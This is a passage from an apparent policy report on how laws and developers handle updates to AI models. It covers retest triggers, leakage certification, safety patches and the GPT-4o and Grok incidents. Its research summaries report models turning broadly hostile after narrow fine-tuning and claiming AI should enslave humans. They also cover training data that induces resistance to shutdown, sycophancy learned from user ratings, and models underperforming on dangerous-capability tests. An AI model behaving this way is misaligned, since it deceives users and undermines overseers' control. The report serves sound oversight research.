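No federal measure has displaced these laws. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, provides for possible lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration considers excessive, but an order cannot itself repeal a state law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says New York's law is in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal standard.

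Several proposals in Congress would do more. A House draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

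Only the Senate draft would move towards the FDA's control over which products enter the market. Its effect on updates would depend on whether the blocking power covered modified versions of models already on sale. If it covered only new models, a developer could release a modest model and strengthen it afterwards.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write a list of permitted changes into a statute. But the developer decides when to publish a new report, and that decision matters more the faster models change.

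### Four changes under each law

Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Its revenue is above $500 million and it has signed the Code of Practice. It makes four changes:

- It adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026.
- It fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, using 10<sup>22</sup> operations.
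- It runs a long round of reinforcement learning, using 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which makes the model far better at finding security flaws in software.
- It trains a new base model with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The table treats the later-starting laws as already in force.

| Change | EU rules for models, with the Code | EU high-risk product that uses the model | California, New York and Illinois |
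|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Updated documentation, if the old text is now wrong | New assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Probably nothing |
| Small fine-tune | Updated documentation; new model report only if the risk has materially changed | New assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Nothing, unless the company's own test counts it |
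| Large reinforcement-learning run | Same model in law, but a new risk assessment and updated report before release | New assessment likely | Transparency report, under any reasonable test |
| New base model | New model: notice to the Commission, full risk assessment and new report | New assessment likely | Transparency report |

The state laws probably do not cover changes to the system prompt. The modifications that California's statute names are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change the weights. A lawyer could still argue that the prompt is part of the model, because the statute defines an AI model broadly as "an engineered or machine-based system". A company that relaxed its filter on biology questions might not need a new transparency report either, since the weights would stay the same. But it could break the law if its framework listed the filter as a safeguard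 against catastrophic risk, because it must comply with the framework.

If a small fine-tune unexpectedly made a model more willing to help with cyberattacks, the company would have to update its EU report only once it had reason to suspect the change. A company that ran no safety tests on minor updates would probably have no such reason, so the change could go unreported.

The results change if an outside company does the reinforcement learning on a copy of the model. In the EU, the company becomes a provider, since its 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations are 40% of the original computation, above the threshold of a third. In California, it does not become a frontier developer, because the law counts only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model. California law would then not require anyone to publish a transparency report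 on the stronger version.

An older model can also come under the state laws when further training raises its total computation. A model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is below the limit. If the developer later adds a round of reinforcement learning that uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the developer has to treat the result as a frontier model.

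### When developers repeat their own safety tests

The laws rely heavily on developers' judgement, so the companies' own rules for repeating safety tests matter a great deal. The early rules used numerical thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for them after a fourfold increase in risk-relevant areas, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

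Effective computation is the number of training operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, meaning how much it gets from each operation. The new base model in the example uses three times as many operations as the old one, so it would exceed OpenAI's trigger with no gain in efficiency. It would reach Anthropic's if the method had become a third more efficient, and Google's if it had become twice as efficient.

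The reinforcement-learning run would probably trigger none of the three. It increases total computation by a factor of only 1.4, although it makes the model far better at finding security flaws. Google's and Anthropic's time limits exist partly for such cases, but a capable team can finish a run like this in less than three months.

Companies have since replaced numerical thresholds with judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, significant changes in how it offers an existing model (such as new features or published weights), and minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Anthropic's February 2026 revision relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months, with a further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

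OpenAI's newer rule is better suited to reinforcement learning and new tools, which its old numerical criteria covered poorly. But a company can discover an unexpected increase only by testing for it, so the rule for minor updates depends on a simpler check that the company runs every time. Under the Code of Practice, signatories are expected to run such lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, for instance by time, training computation or stage of development.

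### Version names and change logs

Customers need to know when and how a model has changed. They don't need a full safety report for this. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 items of public information about their main models, including whether they published a versioning protocol, a change log and a policy for retiring models. Developers could contest their scores, and eight did. The average was 37 out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. Of the 100 items, 82 were satisfied by at least one developer, so most of the missing disclosures were feasible.

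The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. That edition changed the items and scored some companies for the first time, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Readers can also learn little about updates from the overall scores, because these cover everything from data labour to energy use, and a developer can score well on versioning but badly overall.

An index of this kind records whether a document exists, but a changelog may not be very informative. OpenAI's changelog dates each change to the model behind "chat-latest", but customers still have to run tests to find out which tasks got worse. Fuller disclosure is possible for system prompts. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps, which readers can compare line by line.

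The law does not guarantee customers a list of the changes made to a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report on each new or substantially modified model, but not to keep a running list of changes. The Code of Practice expressly requires a change log, but in a confidential report to the AI Office.

### A shared limit on capability

In late 2026, two leading developers began to discuss a common trigger. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

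Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word (strictly, the piece of a word) that actually comes next. With N such probabilities p, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and a company can calculate it for any model whose probabilities it can see.

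Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together on the question, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The four changes in the example support his objection. The new base model would probably predict text better, so a perplexity limit could catch it. The reinforcement-learning run could make the model much better at finding security flaws while leaving its perplexity unchanged or even worse. A company close to the limit would then have a reason to focus on reinforcement learning. A limit based on performance at dangerous tasks would catch both changes, but such tests are harder to standardise, and a model can score low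 on them if its developer does not try hard to bring out its abilities.

A shared limit would still correct a weakness in the state laws, which let each large developer write its own test for a substantial modification. If all companies used the same measure and the same limit, one company could not classify an update as minor when its competitors would have to justify a similar one. The companies would also have to agree on which version of a system to measure, because the same weights can perform very differently with new tools or more time to reason. Someone outside the companies would have to take the measurements, because otherwise a developer could report the score of a weaker version than the one it sells.

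## Can a developer show that an update changed only what it was meant to?

Rules that let a developer clear a change in advance depend on the change staying within its declared limits. The maker of a single-task device can check this by testing the new version against acceptance criteria for that task. A general-purpose model performs thousands of tasks, and training it on one can alter how it performs others, so its developer also needs evidence about tasks the update was not meant to affect.

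### What an average score hides

Developers usually check an update with a regression test, which compares the old and new versions' scores on the same questions. The change in score depends only on the number of answers the update fixed minus the number it broke, so it can be small even when both numbers are large. Suppose a new version fixes 80 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 60. Its score rises by two percentage points, but customers who relied on any of those 60 answers are worse off.

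An update can raise a model's average score while making it worse on many questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. More than half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change, but among the rest, results improved on 34% and got worse on 28%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but among the questions that could show a change, results improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. A test that asked each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

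Researchers call a regression on a single answer a "negative flip". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these flips in six updates of open models. The new model's confidence best predicted flips on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often with hard maths and programming, but no signal worked everywhere. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, by 1.8 points, because the old version got some requests wrong that the new one had got right.

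### Declaring the scope before training

Usama and Qadir propose counting changed decisions instead of comparing scores. Their test has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of that description. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Any later edit to the text would produce a different code, so the developer cannot quietly redraw the scope to fit the results.
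2. The developer trains the update.
3. It runs the old and new versions on the same random sample of requests, none of which it used for training or for choosing between candidate updates.
4. It counts the out-of-scope requests on which the two versions make different decisions. Their share of all out-of-scope requests is the leakage.

A developer can check for leakage, meaning changes outside the update's declared scope, by comparing the old and new versions' responses to ordinary customer requests. It doesn't need to know the correct answers, because it compares the versions only with each other. It must also report how much traffic the scope covers, because a developer that declared everything in scope would have no leakage, whatever the update changed.

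The total share of decisions that an update changes has two parts:

total change = m × in-scope change rate + (1 − m) × leakage

One of the study's updates taught a Qwen model to file science and technology news under business. Its scope was sorting news articles by topic, which made up 8.9% of the traffic (m = 0.089), and it changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Without any leakage, the total change would have been 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1%, so a 2% cap on total change would have rejected the update even if it had done exactly what its developer declared. The leakage, meaning the share of out-of-scope decisions that changed, was 21.8%, which brought the total change to 22%. Only about a tenth of the changed decisions were in scope.

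### How many requests the test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that leakage is below 5%. If leakage were 5%, each random out-of-scope request would have a 95% chance of getting the same decision from both versions. The chance that n requests all match would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So a developer that finds no changes in 59 such requests can rule out leakage of 5% or more at that confidence level. To rule out leakage of 1% or more, it needs 299 requests without a change.

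A test this small often fails good updates. An update with true leakage of 1% would fail about 45% of the time, because at least one of the 59 requests would show a change. If the developer decides beforehand to tolerate one change, the test needs 93 requests, and the same update would pass about 76% of the time.

With a standard test, the developer also has to fix the number of requests in advance. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, a developer recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five requests and stopped at the first good result. This certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, the level the bound was supposed to rule out. Usama and Qadir use tests that stay valid however often the developer checks the results. For an update with no leakage and a limit of 2%, these tests need 172 or 451 requests, depending on the version, compared with 149 for a single test of fixed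 size.

Servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change a close decision. Testing more requests does not remove this source of error. Rerunning the unchanged Qwen model with different batches changed 0.71% of its multiple-choice decisions, and the same test on a Llama model changed 0.95%. At Qwen's rate, an update that altered nothing would pass the 299-request test only about 12% of the time. A provider therefore cannot certify a change rate much below 1% unless it can make its servers give identical results every time.

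### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir trained 256 update variants on models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. For the medicine, law and news rule updates, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared scope.

The medical update to Qwen is the most instructive case because it would have passed an ordinary regression test. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 medical exam questions, and its accuracy rose by 2.2 points on medical questions and by 1.1 points on everything else. But 9.9% of its answers outside medicine changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong.

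The news update failed partly because of the order of the answer options in its training questions. "Science and technology" was always option D and "business" was always option C, so the model learned partly to prefer C to D. More than four-fifths of the decisions it changed outside the scope moved to C, whatever the question was about. When the researchers shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%. A developer that read only its own description of the update would not have expected it to affect legal or medical questions.

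An update that taught 400 deliberately false facts to Qwen did far more damage. On every question, training rewarded an answer the model had previously treated as wrong, and the model began to avoid the answer it would otherwise have chosen on all questions. Its accuracy outside the update's scope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

Similar changes appear in models that people already use. Ten publicly available adaptations of the same base models changed between 6% and 14% of decisions, though their average accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, a version of Llama adapted to Russian, changed 14.1% of its decisions on English questions.

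A developer could try to predict how far an update's effects will spread and declare a wider scope. Predicting this from subject matter does not work, since answers to questions that resembled the training data were hardly more likely to change than other answers. A short trial run of the training predicted the changes well in seven of eight cases, but to keep leakage to 5%, a developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic in scope.

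### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

An update can have more serious side effects than changed exam answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The examples contained only code, with no comments or explanations. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% before. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

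Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model learns the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. The retrained model still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

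Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but learning to misbehave in general fits the training examples more efficiently and is more stable, so ordinary training tends to produce general misbehavior. Experts in a survey had failed to predict this result.

Data that looks harmless is a greater worry than insecure code, which no sensible developer would knowingly use to train a product. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which Anthropic found after release that a set of business-skills examples had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. They built an automated search for such data and found 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training material but each caused one of eight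 unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers read 64 datasets and tried to identify the behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

The count does not show how common such data is, because the search was designed to find it. But it does show that a careful person reading the data is a weak safeguard, and that an AI reader may be a better one. Two other findings point the same way:

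- *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a change of style that also made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for making the text warmer required every fact to stay the same.
- *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that documents a model reads in earlier training can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. A dataset that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for its successor.

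The size of these effects varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on unrelated questions. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. However, the training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so individual figures are uncertain.

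Their results also show that averages can hide changes in behaviour. Most earlier studies gave each model a single score, based on as few as eight questions. Models retrained on insecure code scored zero on those eight questions, yet they had become noticeably more discriminatory. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

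### Training the update to stay in scope

Usama and Qadir looked for what separates updates that leak from those that do not. Leakage closely followed how far the update had moved the model's answer probabilities on out-of-scope questions. They measured this movement by KL divergence, which for a set of possible answers is

KL = Σ p<sub>old</sub> × ln(p<sub>old</sub> / p<sub>new</sub>)

Suppose the old model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. The smallest shift that can change the decision to B makes both probabilities 0.5, which is a divergence of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02. If the old model had given A a probability of 0.9, the smallest such shift would have a divergence of 0.37, about 18 times as large. An update therefore tends to flip the answers the old model was least sure of. Across all 256 variants, the rank correlation between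 divergence and leakage was 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

Training for less time or mixing the new weights with the old ones reduced leakage, but for the news rule, either leakage stayed too high or much of the intended change disappeared. A method the researchers call anchoring worked. During training, it also gives the model unmarked out-of-scope questions and penalises it whenever its answer probabilities differ from the old model's. Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty to confine misbehaviour to its training task.

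The table gives leakage with and without anchoring for the two main models.

| Update | Share of traffic in scope | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 18.4% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 11.1% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule | 8.9% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the plain updates could be certified as having leakage below 5%. With anchoring, and a stronger penalty where necessary, all six updates were certified after 200 to 1,750 unmarked requests. The certificates also held on about 12,000 questions that the researchers had set aside and never used during development.

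Anchoring reduced the update's gain for Qwen on a larger set of medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2, depending on the version. The anchoring questions must also have the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect, since anchoring on general chat text barely helped. No version of a third model, Mistral 7B, could reliably be certified.

A bigger reservation is that all these figures come from one recent study of small updates, each with a single purpose and at most a few thousand training examples. The method suits such narrow corrections much better than a new version of a general-purpose model, which is supposed to improve many things at once. The developer of a new version would have to declare most traffic in scope, and a certificate for the small remainder would be of little use.

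Under a 5% limit, a service that makes a million out-of-scope decisions a day could also change 50,000 of them and keep its certificate. Those changes may fall mostly on one group of requests. The anchored version of the false-facts update leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen, but it changed about nine in ten answers to questions about related facts that it was supposed to leave alone. Usama and Qadir advise developers to certify important categories separately.

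### Why the method fails for chat

Most people use general-purpose models for conversation, where replies are several paragraphs long and can't be compared by option letter as multiple-choice answers can. Usama and Qadir gave the old and updated models 2,000 opening messages from real conversations and used another model to judge whether the two replies to each message had the same substance.

No update could be certified, and neither could the unchanged model. Rerunning the same model with different batches altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. Each word of a reply depends on the words before it, so a tiny difference near the start can change the rest. Plain updates changed 40% to 51% of replies. The best anchored versions of Qwen changed 23% to 25%, barely more than rerunning the model did, but the test could not show which of those changes the update had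 caused. The researchers had not checked the judging model against human judges, so some of the measured changes may be its mistakes.

A provider can still test some parts of a conversation. Whether a model refuses a request, for example, is a yes-or-no decision, however long the reply. On 720 unsafe requests, rerunning the unchanged models altered 0.3% to 1.0% of refusals, while the medical update altered 1.4% to 2.1%. A provider could test other yes-or-no features in the same way, such as whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor. For whole replies, Usama and Qadir suggest running models in a way that batching cannot affect, or certifying only the change beyond what rerunning causes.

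### Testing whether the changes do harm

A leakage certificate shows where an update changed a model's behavior, not whether the changes are good. If the declared scope was medicine, an update that made every medical answer worse would pass as long as it changed nothing else, while one that corrected a tenth of the model's legal answers would fail. A developer would also need at least one method that tests for harm.

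*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions of a model can differ in accuracy only where they give different answers. If they disagree on 1% of requests, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than one percentage point, and the developer can establish this without knowing any correct answers. If they disagree more often, the developer needs correct answers only for a sample of the disagreements. In tests that replayed past data, 56% of harmless updates needed no marked answers. The others needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the developer marked requests at random. The tests covered classification tasks, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee does not extend to replies that a person or another model has to judge.

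The medical update to Qwen could rightly pass under this method, because accuracy did not fall. Whether the update is acceptable depends on the customer. A student practising for exams may not mind if 9.9% of answers change and slightly more are right than before, but a law firm that has checked the old version's answers would have to check them again.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test each subject, language or customer group separately and keep the old model if the evidence falls short. Their main point concerns the burden of proof. One rule lets a developer release an update unless a test detects harm, while a stricter rule requires a test showing that any loss is within a set limit. The maker of Fibresolve had to meet the stricter rule. Under the looser rule, a test with little data helps the developer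 because it is less likely to detect harm.

In one simulation, an update harmed one of 32 groups, with 512 test cases in each group. The looser rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the stricter rule in 2.6%. The simulated loss was 2.2 points, only slightly over the limit of 2.0, so most of those releases would have done little damage. But the looser rule can also release updates that cause large losses. With a true loss of 20 points, a limit of 5 and a small test whose standard error is 10 points, it would still release the update 56% of the time, while the stricter rule would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

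The stricter rule needs a lot of test data. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to real images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the update had improved average accuracy, because the tests were too small to prove that results had not worsened for any group. A provider with millions of logged requests could run bigger tests, but it would still need to know the correct answers to those requests.

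A third approach restricts the update itself. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights within which the model provably meets a stated requirement, then adjust any update so that the weights fall inside that region. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer used. But someone has to write the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check it, which may be feasible for "keep classifying these images correctly" and is much harder for "do not encourage self-harm".

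### Errors that build up over many updates

Even a reliable test is sometimes wrong, and frequent updates create more chances for error. Medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for a gradual decline through a series of changes that each looked acceptable. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval rule did not control the error across the whole series. Rules that did control it prevented most of the decline and still approved most useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such rules assume the data stay the same over time, but hospital data often change.

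The same danger arises when a developer tests many candidate updates on the same data and releases one that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful to release, and the developer released one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut that to 3.0%.

Leakage, or change outside an update's declared scope, also accumulates. Usama and Qadir prove that the total change outside all declared scopes is at most the sum of the leakage from each update. After 20 updates with 5% leakage each, that bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. At the seven-week pace of OpenAI's "chat-latest", 20 updates would take less than three years.

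A developer can get a tighter limit on total change by comparing the newest version directly with the original, as the FDA asks device makers to do. When the researchers applied four anchored updates in a row to Qwen, adding up the separate certificates gave a limit of 12.0%, while a direct comparison gave 5.2%. The same four updates without anchoring changed 19.0% of the decisions outside their scopes.

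But each new update adds a scope, and the certificate covers only what lies outside all of them. After the four updates to Qwen, about 41% of the traffic was inside at least one scope.

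## How should safety patches and rollbacks be handled?

A provider that finds a dangerous fault in a deployed model can fix it at once or test the fix first. Testing gives the fault more time to do harm, but a rushed fix may cause new faults, which on a hosted model reach every user at about the same time. Medical device makers have a similar problem. US device law lets them release many security patches quickly, but a software fix for the riskiest devices usually has to wait for FDA approval.

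### Two timetables for security patches

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. In its marketing submission, the maker must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report.

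The maker must then release patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk. For critical flaws that "could cause uncontrolled risks", it must release a patch as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

Neither timetable sets a number of days, so a maker could justify a monthly cycle for one product and a yearly one for another. The boundary between the two timetables is also vague. The FDA's older guidance uses "unacceptable" and "uncontrolled" to mean the same thing, so only the word "critical" separates the two groups, and the section does not define it.

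According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the duties apply to submissions filed on or after March 29, 2023. Many devices already in hospitals are therefore not covered. An older device comes under the duties only when its maker changes it in a way that needs the agency's review.

### Fewer reports for quick fixes

The deadlines come from non-binding FDA guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA asks makers to judge each flaw by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt, then classify the risk as controlled or uncontrolled. The same flaw can be a controlled risk in one device and an uncontrolled risk in another. In one FDA example, a device has an unused communication port, but its design stops anyone from loading new software onto it remotely, so the risk is controlled.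 Another device with an open port lacks that protection, so its risk is uncontrolled.

A patch for a controlled risk counts as an enhancement. The maker does not have to report it as a correction, and the FDA typically does not review it before release. A maker that fixes an uncontrolled risk must normally report the correction, as it would for most recalls. But the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the maker meets four conditions:

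1. The maker knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the flaw.
2. As soon as possible, and within 30 days of learning of the flaw, the maker tells customers and users about it, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for the fix.
3. As soon as possible, and within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes it, so that the remaining risk is acceptable.
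4. It actively participates in an information sharing analysis organisation, a group whose members exchange security warnings, and gives that group its notices to customers.

Neither the interim protection nor the final fix should create more risk than the original flaw. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker has no patch ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. This temporarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and the maker releases a patch within 60 days. In another, a maker patches an implantable heart device on time but has to report to the FDA because it doesn't belong to an information-sharing group.

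The policy excuses the maker from only one report to the FDA. The maker must still decide whether the patch needs a new submission and must still report injuries. In effect, the agency gives up some information so that customers learn of the flaw sooner. This seems worthwhile because a hospital, unlike the FDA, can unplug a device. But the maker classifies the risk itself, and if it decides that the risk is controlled, the 30-day and 60-day periods never start. The policy also excludes loss of confidential data from its definition of patient harm. A rule for AI models could not copy that exclusion, because private data can leak through a chatbot's answers.

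### Safety changes before approval

Makers of devices with premarket approval (PMA) have one way to make a safety change before the FDA approves it. They file a Special PMA Supplement, also known as "Changes Being Effected". On its page about supplements, the FDA limits this to four kinds of change. A maker may:

- add or strengthen a warning or similar caution on the label;
- add or strengthen an instruction for safe use;
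- delete a misleading, false or unsupported indication;
- add a test or specification to its manufacturing and quality checks, or otherwise make the product more reliably pure, strong or consistent.

The maker has to mark the file as a Special PMA Supplement, fully explain the basis for the change, and give the date it takes effect. It must then wait for the FDA to acknowledge that the change qualifies.

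The FDA's *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) calls the route a "narrow exception" and requires newly acquired safety information that the maker has not already sent to the agency. A new warning also needs reasonable evidence that the device causes the problem, and a maker cannot use the route to add warnings merely to protect itself from lawsuits. Even a qualifying change is temporary until the FDA rules on it.

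One company used the route to add a second wiping station to its production line after it found stray radioactive contamination on a wire for treating blood vessels. A company that redesigned a heart implant to stay more securely in a patient's chest could not use it, although the new design might well be safer. The FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* also exclude software changes from the route. A maker that finds a dangerous bug in a device covered by those conditions can therefore strengthen the warning to doctors almost at once, but it generally needs approval before it can fix the bug.

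The FDA's reasoning is that a redesigned part can make a device worse, while an extra warning or inspection hardly can. Few changes to an AI model are that harmless. A filter comes closest because it leaves the weights alone, but it can block requests that people need answered. Warnings also do less good for AI models than for devices. A surgeon may read a notice about an implant, but few chatbot users would see a notice that the model had become too agreeable, and those who did would have trouble correcting for it.

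### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company's later and fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the sequence:

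| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

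The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. The company relied on the test results and user trial and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

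The user trial was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model partly to earn. A model that flatters people will tend to do well in both the trial and the training.

OpenAI's response resembled the FDA's sequence for security flaws, with an interim protection followed by a proper fix. The change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, and the rollback removed the cause. The response took far less than 60 days, since OpenAI only had to change its own servers. The time limits for devices are more realistic for a company that publishes its weights and relies on others to install the fix.

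The rollback presumably also removed the improvements to memory and fresher data, since they were part of the same update. OpenAI gives this drawback little attention in its accounts. If the company had released each change separately, it could have withdrawn the feedback signal alone and would have had a better chance of knowing which change was at fault.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements or when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations.

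### xAI's system prompt in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three failures in six months with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. All three involved written instructions to the model rather than new weights.

In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Babuschkin later posted that the employee had thought the change would help.

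At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday in May, an xAI employee instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and a streaming service. The replies had apparently stopped by Thursday, but xAI did not explain the change for nearly two days, according to Newsday (2025). The company said the employee had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and, as VentureBeat reported, set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

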